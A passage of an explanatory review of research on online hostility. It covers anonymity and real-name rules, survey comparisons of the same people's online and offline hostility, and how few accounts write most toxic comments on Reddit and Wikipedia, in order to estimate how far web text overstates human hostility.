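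It is also unclear how much anonymity the law removed. Most large Korean sites already checked identities when people signed up, so existing users did not have to do anything new. If the law changed their behaviour, it probably did so by reminding them that the police could find them. Cho and Kim also studied a newspaper forum that had always displayed real names. Swear words appeared in 4.7% of its posts both before and after the law. By the autumn of 2007, that was a larger share than on the portal, where people used pseudonyms.

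Other Korean research found smaller or less consistent effects. Woo, Nah and Choi (2010), in *An empirical analysis of the effect of the real-name system on internet bulletin boards*, studied a community portal in the weeks around the law's introduction. Slander and swearing decreased only in replies to abusive posts, not in original posts or other replies. The law may have discouraged retaliation but not unprovoked abuse. According to government regulator figures reported by Global Voices, malicious comments made up 13.9% of forum messages in 2007 and only 0.9 percentage points less in 2008. In August 2012 the Constitutional Court of Korea unanimously struck the law down in *Confirmation of unconstitutionality of Article 44-5, Paragraph 1, Sub-paragraph 2*. The judges noted that the regulator's research showed no significant fall in defamatory and insulting posts, and that the rule was driving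 Koreans to foreign websites.

### When commenters choose whether to sign

Some sites let each person decide whether to give a name, so researchers can compare named and anonymous comments on the same page. Differences between sites don't affect this comparison, but people who choose to give their names may differ from those who don't.

Rost, Stahel and Frey (2016), in *Digital Social Norm Enforcement*, analysed about 532,000 comments on a German petition site, where 29% of commenters chose to be anonymous. About a fifth of the comments contained at least one aggressive expression. Named commenters were slightly more aggressive than anonymous ones, even on the same petition. The gap was wider for controversial petitions and for those connected with a scandal in the news. Rost and colleagues argue that aggressive named commenters were enforcing social norms. Someone who publicly condemns a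 greedy executive wants to be identified, because a signed accusation carries more weight and may win the signer some admiration.

Their measure of aggression includes much moral condemnation. One of the comments they list as most aggressive calls a politician's theses "inhuman" and "racist" and says they have no place in his party. That is harsh, but quite different from threatening a stranger. People who comment on petitions also do so to take a public stand, so the result may not apply to a forum about football or phones. It does show that fear of being identified does not restrain people who are proud of their anger.

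Newspaper comments followed the more familiar pattern, in which anonymous comments are more often hostile than signed ones. *Anonymity and Inhibition in Newspaper Comments* (Knustad and Johansson, 2021) examined 1,400 comments on political articles in the Washington Post and the New York Times, where people could use a real name or a pseudonym. Two coders who could not see the usernames judged which comments were toxic, counting sarcasm and exaggeration as well as insults. They rated 30.7% of the 1,181 anonymous comments as toxic, compared with 20.5% of the 219 signed with real names.

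The effect size, a Cramér's phi of 0.08, is tiny on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. Squaring it shows that anonymity accounted for less than 1% of the variation in whether a comment was toxic. In a fuller model that allowed for the newspaper, the date, the individual writer and the comment's place in the thread, anonymity raised the odds of toxicity by 45%, but this increase was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from a slight decrease to more than a doubling. The newspaper mattered more, since the odds of toxicity were 2.6 times as high at the Washington Post as at the New York Times. Knustad and Johansson suspect that the New York Times, which used machine learning to help its moderators, was deleting more of the toxic comments before anyone could count them.

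Cho and Kwon's Korean commenters could also choose whether to log in through a social media account that displayed their profile. Those who did were abusive in 10.7% of their comments, compared with 17.0% for the others. But among people who wrote no more than three comments, the two shares were almost identical, at 13.0% and 13.1%. The gap came from frequent commenters, including one without a linked account who wrote 48 comments, 32 of them abusive. It is hard to know whether a visible profile would have restrained him or whether he would have refused to link one.

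### How much hostility anonymity adds

Most of these comments are more than ten years old, and newer research on identity rules has mostly not measured how name rules affect hostility. Kim, Han and Jiang (2023), in *The impact of comment history disclosure on online comment posting behaviors*, studied a website that began showing each user's past comments. People then posted fewer malicious comments, but also fewer comments of every kind, so the hostile share may not have fallen. *User Anonymity and Information Quality of Social Media* compares two Chinese investment platforms that introduced real-name verification at different times, and finds that verification improved the quality of the information people posted. That isn't evidence about hostility, because inaccurate posts can be polite.

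The largest credible estimates come from the Korean portal and the two American newspapers, where the abusive or toxic share of comments was about one and a half times as high when commenters were less identifiable. The Korean regulator's figures suggest almost no difference, and on the German petition site the difference ran slightly the other way. Anonymity therefore probably raises the hostile share of public comments by between nothing and half. If 5% of a site's pseudonymous comments are hostile, a real-name rule that people obeyed would leave that share at 3.3% or more, at least two thirds of its original level.

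This range applies mainly to lasting pseudonyms, because the Korean portal made it hard to change names and the American newspapers required an account. Throwaway accounts are probably worse. Swearing fell at the Huffington Post when the site ended them, even though people kept their invented names. Disqus, a company that runs comment sections, reported a similar difference in a promotional piece that Omernick and Sood cite, rating 61% of posts under pseudonyms as positive, compared with 51% under real names and 34% from people with no account. Disqus had a commercial interest in pseudonyms, and people who mean to cause trouble may avoid opening an account. Still, "anonymous" is too broad a term to predict how hostile a site will be, and asking what a user would lose by being banned is more useful.

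None of these studies measures D as a whole, because all the commenters were online. People who sign their comments still write to strangers whose faces they cannot see, and in the laboratory the lack of eye contact mattered more than anonymity. D could therefore be well above 1 even if names made no difference.

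## Whether people who are hostile online are hostile offline

None of the experiments or rule changes described so far tracked how the same people behaved offline. That is hard to do because everyday conversation is rarely recorded, but a survey can ask the same person about both settings. Bor and Petersen, two political scientists at Aarhus University in Denmark, made the most thorough attempt. *The Psychology of Online Political Hostility* (2021) reports eight studies they carried out with 8,434 people in the United States and Denmark to find out why political discussions seem so much nastier online.

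People have a much worse impression of political discussions online than face to face. When Bor and Petersen asked people to rate how positive the tone of these discussions was, from 0 to 1, Americans gave face-to-face discussions 0.49 and online ones 0.35. Danes gave them 0.60 and 0.36. There are several possible explanations for this gap, though most people would say that the internet brings out the worst in us.

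### The mismatch hypothesis and its rival

Bor and Petersen divided the mismatch hypothesis, which blames online hostility on a psychology suited to face-to-face contact, into three claims. The first is that people behave differently online. For example, a woman who argues politely about taxes over dinner becomes abusive on Facebook, where she can't see anyone wince. The second is about selection, with online discussions attracting people who are hostile anyway or putting off people who are not. The third is that perception is biased, so people find a remark more hostile in writing than they would in conversation.

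Changed behaviour would raise D. Selection would raise S, because hostile people would write more of the text. Biased perception would affect neither, because it doesn't change the text.

Bor and Petersen came to favour a rival account, in which some people are hostile in political discussions because they want status, and they behave this way both online and offline. Such a person might bully his brother-in-law about immigration at a family party and strangers about it on Facebook. Six people hear him at the party, but thousands may read him on Facebook, so online discussions would feel more hostile even if nobody behaved worse in them.

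### The same people in both places

In four of the studies, Bor and Petersen asked people how often they had been hostile in political discussions online and, separately, face to face. The answers ran from "never" to "several times a day", which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 1. In the first three surveys, they asked about comments that "could be taken as" offensive or as a threat, a phrase meant to give people an excuse and so make hostility easier to admit. They also asked about comments that respondents later regretted, and about posts that a website had deleted or flagged, which have no offline equivalent. The fourth survey allows a better comparison because it used the same eight items for both settings, including cursing a lot, making fun of opponents, humiliating people for their views and threatening them.

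| Survey | People | Average offline | Average online | Correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First US survey | 1,515 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.89 |
| Denmark | 954 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.87 |
| Second US survey | 998 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.80 |
| Third US survey | 770 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.84 |

These correlations are very high for survey research. In the third US survey, differences in offline hostility accounted for about 70% of the differences in online hostility (the square of the correlation). People who said they were never hostile offline had predicted online hostility scores between 0.003 and 0.028, close to "never" on a scale where "only occasionally" is about 0.17. There is therefore little sign that people who are gentle offline become hostile online.

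The hostile people also tended to have a strong desire for status. Bor and Petersen measured this with a questionnaire on status-driven risk-taking, in which respondents answer questions such as whether they would enjoy fame and power despite a high risk of assassination. In the three surveys that included it, scores had correlations of 0.39 to 0.56 with hostility, and the correlations were nearly the same for online and offline hostility.

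They used a similar comparison to check whether online hostility might be unintended. If being online makes it harder to control one's temper, people who already struggle to manage their emotions should be more hostile than others by a wider margin online than offline. These people were more hostile, but by about the same margin in both settings. In the first US survey, the standardised coefficient relating this difficulty to hostility was 0.33 offline and 0.32 online.

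Bor, Marie and colleagues (2026) later found the same pattern elsewhere. For *Social media users experience more political hostility in less economically equal and less democratic societies*, they surveyed 15,202 people in 30 countries, from Sweden to Iraq, about five kinds of hostility, ranging from ridicule to harassment. The standardised coefficient linking offline to online hostility was 0.77, and above 0.5 in every country. Status-driven risk-taking also predicted online hostility in every country, with an average coefficient of 0.32, but strong dislike of one political camp compared with the other did not predict it.

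People encountered hostility online much more often in some countries than in others. On a scale from 0 to 1, average exposure was 0.18 in Sweden and 0.46 in Turkey. It tended to be higher in countries with weaker democracy and less equal incomes. If the design of social media were the main cause of hostility, one would expect less variation, because the big platforms work in much the same way everywhere.

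People who are hostile in political debates also look like the people who commit most other aggression. Petersen and Bor (2022), in *Hostility in political debates online and offline*, found that in both settings the hostile people were mainly young men, and their main targets were other young men.

All of this rests on what people say about themselves, so evidence from official records is especially valuable. Rasmussen, Bor and Petersen, in *The offline roots of online hostility* (2024), linked Danish Twitter users' posts to administrative records from their childhood and adult life. According to a summary by Bor and colleagues, people with more hostile tweets had more criminal verdicts. But a verdict is a crude measure of how someone treats people, since a man who shouts at his children every evening may have no criminal record. Such records also miss personality traits that never lead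 to a conviction, according to PsyPost's *Hostile tweets linked to upbringing and legal troubles, study finds*.

### The same ranking or the same level

A correlation of 0.84 alone doesn't rule out that the internet makes people more hostile. Suppose four people make 1, 2, 4 and 9 hostile remarks a month in person, and 2, 4, 8 and 18 online. Everyone is twice as hostile online, and the correlation is 1. It would also be 1 for any other positive multiple. The correlation shows that people who are more hostile than others offline tend to be more hostile than others online too, but D is about the level of hostility, which here depends on the multiple.

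The coefficient of 0.77 from the 30 countries has the same limitation. Bor and colleagues converted each person's online and offline hostility scores separately into distances from the national average, in standard deviations. This removes any difference between average online and offline hostility, so the coefficient would have been the same if every respondent had been three times as hostile online.

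Bor and Petersen also compared each person's level of hostility online and offline, and found slightly less online in all four surveys. The differences were tiny, from 0.001 to 0.02 on the 0-to-1 scale, and only those in Denmark and the second US survey were statistically significant. They could statistically reject a rise of 0.01 or more online in every survey. In the third US survey, where the offline average was 0.18, a rise of 0.01 would be about 6%. If people's answers are accurate, these results rule out a doubling. In the 30-country survey, Bor and colleagues also found average levels of hostility online and offline to be "virtually identical".

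These comparisons are about how often people are hostile, whereas D is about the hostile share of what they say. The two differ if people talk more in one setting than in the other. Someone who discusses politics ten times a month in person and five times online, and insults an opponent once a month in each setting, is hostile in 10% of their in-person discussions and 20% of their online ones. Bor and Petersen's respondents did discuss politics more in person. They scored 0.25 offline and 0.18 online in the first US survey, 0.26 and 0.19 in Denmark, and 0.29 and 0.28 in the third US survey.

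Dividing hostility by talk gives a rough estimate of D for political discussion, about 1.3 in the first US survey, 1.2 in Denmark and 1.0 in the third US survey. The estimates are rough because the answer scales do not count discussions ("a few times a week" could mean two or five) or measure how long each one lasted. Still, they show how people could be equally hostile online and offline, as Bor and Petersen conclude, while a typical political discussion is somewhat more hostile online.

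An estimate between 1.0 and 1.3 fits the Danish experiment, in which political opponents were almost never hostile by either text or video. It is in the lower part of the 1 to 2 range that the laboratory evidence suggested for arguments between strangers. But politics makes up a small part of most people's conversation, and it may be unusual in provoking them offline as well as online. A man who loses his temper about immigration both at dinner and on Facebook may still be ruder online than offline about other subjects, such as football or a stranger's parking. Bor and colleagues cite research suggesting that people who are hostile in one kind of debate tend to be hostile in others, but this too is only about how people rank in hostility relative to one another.

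The internet could also be making people more hostile even if they are equally hostile online and offline. Bor and colleagues acknowledge that some people may be radicalised online and then become hostile offline too. If a year of online quarrels doubled a person's hostility everywhere, that person's D would still be 1. Such an effect would matter a lot to someone deciding whether social media is harmful, but it matters less for whether a corpus overstates hostility, because the skew ratio compares the corpus with how people talk now, whatever the cause.

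### Whether people's answers can be trusted

The survey comparisons of how hostile people are online and offline depend on people reporting their hostility equally well for both settings. If everyone admitted to only half of their hostility in both settings, the comparison would still be right because the errors would cancel. It would be skewed if people hid or overlooked more of their hostility in one setting than in the other.

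People may also want to sound consistent. Someone who has just said that she is never rude in person may feel obliged to say the same about Facebook. Bor and Petersen therefore varied which setting came first in their second and third US surveys, and compared the settings using only each person's first answers. In the second survey, reported hostility was lower online by 0.048, a bigger gap than in the original comparison and again in the unexpected direction. In the third, the difference was 0.019, which was not statistically significant, but the test for whether the two levels were effectively equal was also inconclusive. Bor and colleagues did the same check in 30 countries and again found nearly equal levels.

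Dishonesty is harder to rule out. In a follow-up with 849 Americans, Bor and colleagues used a virtual dice game that lets people admit to bad behaviour safely. In a common version of this method, respondents roll a die in private before a question such as "Have you threatened anyone?" They must say yes if they roll a 1 and no if they roll a 6, and otherwise they tell the truth. The researchers don't know what anyone rolled, so they can't tell whether a particular yes was forced, but they can still work out the rate for the group. Suppose 30% of people say yes. Forced yeses account for 16.7 percentage points, which leaves 13.3 points from the two thirds who answered truthfully, so the real rate is 20%.

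If people had been hiding their hostility in the ordinary survey, the dice game should have produced higher figures, but it gave no evidence that they were. This is reassuring, but the random answers add noise. If half of the 849 people had played the version above and the other half had answered directly, the comparison could easily have missed a fall from 20% in the game to 15% in the direct answers. Some people may also suspect that a computerised die roll isn't private. The game also can't detect hostility in people who honestly believe that they were only being frank.

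People might also apply a laxer standard online, and so not count some remarks as hostile that they would in person. Bor and Petersen tested this by asking 1,317 Americans to imagine hearing or reading a hostile comment at a dinner party, at a town hall meeting, in a private chat group or on a public forum. One comment called people who think immigration levels are sustainable "stupid and irresponsible". Respondents found the comments about equally offensive online and offline, but slightly less inappropriate online, by 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. This difference is too small to hide a large change in behaviour, unless people judge their own comments very differently from other people's.

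Two experiments compared people's self-descriptions with what they wrote. In one, 781 people replied to a Facebook post about immigration, and other people rated the replies for hostility. A statistical model estimated that replies from people who reported being the most hostile online would score 13 points higher on a 100-point scale than replies from people who reported no hostility. Self-reports therefore match how people write to some extent, though a single short reply is a weak test of how closely.

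In the other study, 1,640 people tried to match the tone of a post. Their comments were about 12 points less hostile than the post. If the lack of faces and voices made people write more harshly than they intended, their comments would likely have been more hostile than the post. However, the participants knew researchers would read their comments, which may have made them cautious.

Nobody in this research observed people being hostile offline. The surveys rely on memory, and the experiments measured only writing. Bor described this limitation of the 30-country survey to Dolan (2026), in *Social media users tend to face more political hostility*: "We study self-reports using survey questions and not actual behavior on the internet." He thought surveys were still the best way to compare countries, because software for detecting hostility is not reliable enough across languages.

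### Trolls, sadists and bad days

If the same people are hostile online and offline, personality should predict who writes abuse. Psychologists have found many links between personality and trolling, which means provoking or upsetting people online for its own sake. In 2014 Buckels, Trapnell and Paulhus linked trolling to sadism, the enjoyment of other people's suffering. According to Rasmussen, Osmundsen and Petersen (2026), in *Political engagement and online political hostility among American X/Twitter users*, a central finding of this research is that a fairly small group with extreme traits is responsible for the worst online hate. In *Dark Personality Traits and Online Toxicity*, Cerulli, Tessa and colleagues (2025) summarise a review of 24 articles, which found that psychopathy had the strongest and most consistent links with online misconduct, followed by Machiavellianism and sadism,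 and that narcissism had the weakest.

Much of this evidence comes from questionnaires that ask about both personality and behaviour. As in the cyberbullying surveys, some people may be franker than others about both. Cerulli and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing personality scores with people's actual comments. They recruited 114 American Reddit users, who completed a 42-item test of dark traits and let the researchers download their comments. They used Perspective to score the toxicity of the 56,892 comments, which contained 2.2 million tokens.

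As is usual with questionnaires, the answers correlated with each other. People who scored higher on callous manipulation, which the test calls successful psychopathy, said they posted uncivil comments more often, with a correlation of 0.34. But after the researchers corrected for the number of tests, no dark trait, including sadism, significantly predicted how toxic a person's typical comment was. A scale of past trolling did not predict it either. The single question about how often people posted uncivil comments did predict toxicity, so these Reddit users had some idea of how they came across. People who said that others were often uncivil to them also wrote more toxic comments.

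The study could have missed a link between sadism and online hostility. With 114 people, it could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.31 or more. If the true correlation were 0.2, it would have had roughly a one-in-three chance of finding it. Only 13 people scored far enough above average on sadism for the researchers to class them as sadistic. The main measure was also each person's median toxicity score, which occasional cruelty barely changes. Someone who writes nine harmless comments for every vicious one still has a low median. The researchers also tried measures of insults, threats and other kinds of toxicity and again found no significant link to any dark trait, but the sample was just as small.

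Online and offline hostility are probably linked, but weakly. In Bor and Petersen's experiment with replies on immigration, people who scored two standard deviations higher in general aggressiveness wrote replies that were 5 points more hostile on a 100-point scale. The same difference in status-driven risk-taking corresponded to an increase of only about 2 points, which was not quite statistically significant. Personality therefore predicts the hostility of a single comment much less well than it predicts how people describe their own habits. Correlations above 0.8 between the same people's answers about their online and offline behavior probably also overstate how closely that behavior matches.

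Online hostility also depends on circumstances. Rasmussen and Petersen (2023), in *The event-driven nature of online political hostility*, found that offline events drove every major shift in political hostility on Twitter during the American election year of 2020. Divisive events also drew in users who were not already disposed to hostility. This limits how far fixed traits can explain online abuse, but it doesn't support the claim that the medium changes people, because someone angry enough about the news to swear on Twitter may well have sworn about it offline too.

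### Who takes part and who gets noticed

Bor and Petersen found support for only one part of the mismatch hypothesis, selection, and the effect was small. In the first US survey and in Denmark, status-driven people talked about politics more than others, and the difference was larger online. It was larger mostly because less status-driven people avoided online political discussion, rather than because hostile people sought it out. Gentle people often discussed politics with friends and family in person, where the subject is hard to avoid, but seldom did so online. They seem to avoid politics more than hostility. In the experiment with Facebook posts, making the political post more hostile put people off only slightly, and the effect was about the same for aggressive and peaceful people.

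Bor and Petersen expressed the size of this effect as the chance that a discussion partner scores above the median on status-driven risk-taking. In the first US survey, the chance was 52% offline and 59% online. In Denmark, it was 56% offline and 62% online. In the third US survey, it was 61% offline and 62% online, so there was almost no effect.

Even the larger difference wouldn't change the tone of discussion much. If people above the median were three times as hostile per discussion as people below it, moving from 52% to 59% would raise average hostility by about 7%. Selection would have to be much stronger among the few very hostile people to explain the gap people perceive.

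The remaining explanation is that hostile interactions are easier to see online. Khan, in *Does the Internet Make Us Hostile?*, describes Bor and Petersen's last study as a test of this. Bor and Petersen asked Danes and Americans how often, in political discussions, they saw someone offend or insult them, an acquaintance or a stranger. The average scores, calculated from their regression, are on a scale from 0 ("never") to 1 ("several times a day").

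| Who was insulted | US, offline → online | Denmark, offline → online |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger | 0.28 → 0.34 | 0.17 → 0.38 |
| Someone the respondent knew | 0.27 → 0.30 | 0.14 → 0.21 |
| The respondent | 0.20 → 0.22 | 0.11 → 0.15 |

The biggest difference is in attacks on strangers, which Danes saw more than twice as often online. People rarely overhear strangers arguing about politics in person, but they can read such arguments all day on social media. The difference was much smaller for attacks on the respondents themselves, but these were still somewhat more common online, particularly in Denmark, which suggests that visibility doesn't explain everything. One possible explanation is that a hostile person can attack far more people online than at a party. Bor and Petersen call the evidence for the visibility explanation "initial".

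Rasmussen and colleagues collected more than nine million posts by American users of X, then called Twitter, between 2019 and 2021. They scored each post by how close its words were to the words "political" and "hate", a measure that may pick up some heated but harmless political talk. Users with more hostile posts were more interested in politics, knew more about it and took part in more political activities offline, which doesn't fit the image of trolls as recluses. They also posted more and had more followers. A user of average hostility had about 420 posts and 220 followers, while a user 1.5 standard deviations more hostile had about 900 posts and 370 followers.

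If every follower saw every post, the more hostile user's posts would get about 3.6 times as many views as the other user's. Follower counts don't affect a training corpus, but a crawler that copied both accounts would still collect more than twice as many posts from the more hostile user, even if that user were no ruder online than offline.

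## How few people write most of the hostile text

If hostile people write far more than everyone else, web text will overstate human hostility even if nobody behaves differently online. The factor S in the skew ratio measures this effect. On many sites a small share of accounts writes nearly all the abuse, but S is not necessarily very large, because it depends on how hostile those accounts are per comment, which is harder to measure.

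One of the largest sets of figures comes from *Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit*, for which Kumar, Hancock and colleagues (2022) collected 2.2 billion comments from January 2020 to June 2021. They excluded non-English, very short and very long comments, as well as adults-only forums, where sexual language is often welcome. They scored the rest with Perspective's "severe toxicity" classifier, a stricter version of its usual toxicity score. Only 0.8% of comments, about 14 million, were toxic. Accounts with at least one toxic comment made up 3.1% of all accounts, or about 929,000, and wrote 33.3% of all comments. About 97% of the comments from these accounts were therefore not toxic.

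The researchers classed an account as toxic if any of its comments ever scored above 0.9, then counted every comment above 0.8 from those accounts only. They had a good reason for this restriction. When they checked samples by hand, 72% of the comments above 0.8 from toxic accounts really were toxic, compared with 29% of those from other accounts. But it means that all 14 million toxic comments came, by definition, from the 3.1% of accounts classed as toxic, so that result is not a discovery about how few people are hostile.

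### How the cut-off sets the number of offenders

In *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*, Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025) counted the offending accounts in the same Reddit data again, using lower cut-offs.

| Severe toxicity score | Accounts with at least one such comment | Share of accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.96 million | 3.1% |
| 0.8 | 4.76 million | 13.9% |
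| 0.7 | 7.04 million | 20.6% |
| 0.6 | 9.71 million | 29.4% |
| 0.5 | 11.31 million | 33.1% |

So the offenders are either a tiny minority or a third of all users, depending on the cutoff a researcher chooses. Requiring an account to have two comments above 0.9, rather than one, lowers the share to 1%, and requiring five lowers it to 0.3%. The same comments can therefore support figures that differ by a factor of about a hundred.

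The highest figure is certainly too high. Kumar and colleagues checked a sample of comments that scored above 0.5 from accounts that never scored above 0.9, and only 19% were toxic. We can use this to correct the figure roughly. Lowering the cut-off from 0.9 to 0.5 adds about 10.3 million accounts. If each had one comment above 0.5, and 19% of those comments were toxic, about 2 million of the added accounts would have posted a toxic comment. In the same check, 79% of comments above 0.9 were toxic, which leaves about 0.76 million of the accounts above that cut-off. Together that is about 8% of accounts. The true share could well be higher, because many accounts had more than one comment above 0.5 and the classifier misses some abuse.

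The share of comments that count as toxic also depends on the cut-off. Comments above 0.9 from the 929,000 accounts make up 0.1% of all comments on Reddit, and those above 0.5 make up 3.9%. Comparing Reddit with another site, or with offline talk, requires the same cut-off for both.

### Occasional and serial offenders

Kumar and colleagues also sorted toxic accounts into classes based on the share of each account's comments that were toxic, how many of its forums it posted toxic comments in, and how far its toxicity exceeded the norm in those forums. They could classify only 489,000 accounts, 53% of the total, because the rest had too few comments in forums with a stable norm. The figures in the last two columns are medians.

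| Class | Share of sorted accounts | Share of their toxic comments | Comments per account | Toxic share of comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional | 71% | 71% | 521 | 2.4% |
| Moderate | 24% | 26% | 144 | 7.2% |
| Serial | 4.3% | 3.1% | 25 | 18% |

The name "serial" is misleading, because a typical serial offender wrote fewer toxic comments than a typical occasional one. The typical serial offender wrote 25 comments, of which 18%, or four or five, were toxic, while the typical occasional offender wrote 521, of which 2.4%, or twelve or thirteen, were toxic. Most of the toxic text from these accounts came from busy, mostly civil people who occasionally insulted someone, and very little came from accounts that were nasty most of the time.

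Part of this pattern results from how accounts were selected. An account had to post at least one toxic comment to be in the study, so an account with five comments could not have a toxic share below 20%. Some of the accounts that post little but are often toxic may also be throwaways. A man who often writes about woodworking under one name and occasionally insults people under another will look like two people.

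About 16,000 accounts, roughly 0.05% of all accounts, posted at least 100 toxic comments each. Together they wrote at least 1.6 million, or 11% of all toxic comments. But some of these accounts may just post a lot. An account with 100 toxic comments and 10,000 others is no more hostile per comment than the site as a whole.

### Why a loud minority need not distort the text

Toxic accounts were 3.1% of Reddit's accounts but wrote 33.3% of its comments, about 11 times their share. Lee and colleagues describe this imbalance as a ratio of 1 to 11 and conclude that social media overrepresents vocal accounts. Taking 11 as the value of S would be a mistake, because people who comment often have more chances to post one toxic comment.

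In a hypothetical group of 100 people, everyone is toxic in 1% of their comments. Ten of them write 1,000 comments each, and the other ninety write five each. All ten of the frequent commenters will almost certainly post at least one toxic comment. Each of the other ninety has only a 4.9% chance (1 − 0.99⁵) of doing so, so about four of them will. That makes about 14 people who ever post a toxic comment, and they write 96% of all the comments. Everyone in the group is equally hostile, the text is toxic at exactly the same rate as the people, and S is 1. Dividing 96% by 14% would give nearly 7 and make the text look seriously distorted.

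If the ten busy people are instead toxic in 2% of their comments and the others still in 1%, the average person's rate is 1.1%, the rate in the text is almost 2%, and S is about 1.8. If the busy people are toxic in only 0.5% of their comments, S is about 0.55. When a few people write nearly everything, even a modest difference between their rate and everyone else's has a large effect on the text.

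Kumar and colleagues did look for such a difference. The correlation between how much an account posted and its tendency to be toxic was 0.01, or practically nothing. That is good evidence against an S anywhere near 11, but it does not show that S is 1. The formula for S can also be written with a correlation:

S = 1 + r × (spread of w / mean of w) × (spread of s / mean of s)

Here w is how much a person writes, s is that person's hostile share, r is the correlation between them, and "spread" means the standard deviation. Online, both spreads are much larger than their means, because most people write little and are never toxic. If the spread of w were five times its mean and the spread of s ten times its mean, a correlation of 0.01 would make S 1.5. Both multiples are invented, but the one for s is plausible. Because 97% of Reddit accounts are at zero, the spread of s there must be more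 than five times its mean.

The counting rule has the opposite effect, making busy accounts look worse than quiet ones even when both are equally toxic. Suppose that each comment, whoever writes it, has a 0.1% chance of scoring above 0.9 and a 0.9% chance of scoring between 0.8 and 0.9. Someone who writes 1,000 comments has a 63% chance of scoring above 0.9 at least once, in which case all of their comments above 0.8 count as toxic. For someone who writes five comments, the chance is 0.5%. On average, the rule would count 0.67% of the busy person's comments and 0.10% of the quiet person's, although the true rate for both is 1%. The true correlation on Reddit could therefore be zero or slightly negative.

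Newer evidence supports the same conclusion, though it is also imprecise. Wang, Abdellatif and colleagues (2026), in *Grievance Politics vs. Policy Debates*, compared political posts from 2022 on Truth Social, which Donald Trump founded, with those in three conservative Reddit forums. On both platforms they found "no strong positive correlation" between how many posts a user made and how toxic those posts were on average. They do not report the coefficient, and a weak correlation can matter, as the formula shows. The Truth Social sample was also small, with fewer than 3,700 users after cleaning. Still, those users averaged well over 100 posts each, compared with about eight or fewer in the Reddit forums, and their posts were slightly less toxic on average.

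American Twitter users are the exception. Rasmussen and colleagues found that more hostile accounts posted about twice as much as less hostile ones, so S was probably above 1 there. Their measure picked up political hatred in particular, whereas Reddit's toxic comments could be about anything. People who hate their political opponents may post much more than people who swear at strangers over a video game.

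### Attacks on Wikipedia's talk pages

On Wikipedia, the people who write the most are the least hostile. In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) studied its talk pages, where editors argue about articles and leave each other messages. At least ten crowdworkers judged whether each of about 116,000 comments contained a personal attack. A classifier trained on these judgments then labelled 0.8% of 2.2 million comments from 2015 as attacks.

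Here too, a few people did a lot of damage. The 34 users who each made more than 20 attacks that year were responsible for almost 9% of all attacks. But almost 80% came from more than 9,000 users who had made fewer than five each. Banning the 34 would have been well worth it, but over 90% of the attacks would have remained.

S depends on the attack rate at different levels of activity. Users with more than 100 comments in the year wrote over 60% of all comments but only 30% of the attacks, so their attack rate was half the average or less. Users with about five comments or fewer wrote 15% of the comments and almost half of the attacks, about three times the average rate. Per comment, the less active group was at least six times as likely to attack someone as the more active group.

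We can roughly estimate S by comparing registered and unregistered users. Unregistered users made up 43% of accounts and attacked someone in 3.1% of their comments, compared with 0.5% for registered users. If we count every account equally, the average attack rate is about 1.6%. The rate in the text is only 0.8%, because registered users wrote more than 90% of it. Assuming that the users within each group are equally hostile, S is about 0.5, so Wikipedia's talk pages would make its contributors look about half as hostile as they are.

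This estimate is weakened by counting accounts rather than people. Wikipedia identifies unregistered users by their internet address, so one person who writes from home, work and a café may count as three. If the worst attackers often return under new addresses or names, the estimate overcounts them, and S is closer to 1.

It is also unclear why the busy users are so mild. Wikipedia forbids personal attacks, and moderators may block attackers before they become busy. But only 11.3% of attacks led to a warning or a block within a week, so blocks can't be the whole explanation. People who enjoy writing an encyclopedia for years may be unusually patient, or they may have learned that insults don't help get their edits accepted. The reason doesn't affect S, but it does affect whether other sites would show the same pattern. On a forum that rewards mockery, for example, the most hostile members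 could easily be the ones who stay.

### Hostile communities and the people who join them

Some hostility is concentrated in communities rather than individuals. In *Community Interaction and Conflict on the Web*, Kumar, Hamilton and colleagues (2018) found that fewer than 1% of Reddit's communities started 74% of its conflicts. (This is a different Kumar from the one who studied toxic accounts.) They defined a conflict as beginning when a member of one community posts a hostile link to a discussion in another, and other members follow it there and comment. In one case, a member of a conspiracy community invited the others to look at the "brainwashed idiots" in a documentary community, and several posted angry comments there.

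The 74% covers only raids by one forum on another, though Lee and colleagues cite it as "74% of all conflict across the platform". The researchers behind the figure counted 1,809 raids in 40 months, or about three every two days, on a site where people wrote 1.8 billion comments in the same period. The figure leaves out ordinary quarrels inside a forum, which must be far more common. Large forums also have more members who might start a conflict. *Extracting Inter-community Conflicts in Reddit* (2018) gives this as the reason larger forums had more conflicts in its own data, and notes that most of those conflicts were minor.

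The raids do show a division of labour that is relevant to S. Very active members of a forum posted the links that started the conflicts, but the members who went over to fight were much less active. The very active members would therefore look worse than average if one counted only who starts fights, while the less active members would if one counted who writes the angry comments.

Political forums provide the best evidence that S could be above 1 on Reddit. Mamakos and Finkel (2023), in *The social media discourse of engaged partisans is toxic*, examined the comments of 6.3 million users in their first year on the site. About one user in six had commented at least five times in partisan forums, whose members lean strongly left or right. These users were more toxic than others even in forums about films or programming, and even when the researchers removed every comment that mentioned politics.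 The difference was 0.26 standard deviations for people who joined forums on one side only and 0.54 for people who joined both. People's toxicity in partisan forums correlated with their toxicity elsewhere at 0.47, and at 0.60 among those with at least 20 comments in each setting.

People who are already uncivil seem to be drawn to political arguments, rather than learning this behaviour in partisan forums. When the researchers followed the same users over time, taking part in partisan forums explained almost none of the variation in their toxicity elsewhere. This explanation also fits Bor and Petersen's surveys, in which status-driven people talked about politics more than others did.

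If these users also write more than others, they raise S, but probably not by much. In a typical non-political forum, the average toxicity score was 13% higher for users who had joined partisan forums on one side and 26% higher for those who had joined forums on both sides. Even if both groups wrote ten times as much as everyone else, S for these forums would be only about 1.09. It could be larger for severe abuse, which average scores barely reflect. It could be larger still for Reddit as a whole, because the same users also write the comments in the partisan forums, where people are more toxic.

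### Ordinary people on a bad day

So far the discussion has treated the share of each person's writing that is hostile as fixed. In *Anyone Can Become a Troll*, Cheng, Bernstein and colleagues (2017) tested whether circumstances can make ordinary people troll. They paid 667 Americans to take a quiz and then join an online discussion. Half got easy puzzles, such as unscrambling "PAPHY", and did well. The other half got hard ones, such as "DEANYON", with too little time, and learned that they had done much worse than average. Everyone then had to comment on an article about why women should vote for Hillary Clinton. The first three comments under the article were civil for some participants and insulting for others. Two experts judged whether each comment was trolling without knowing which group it came from.

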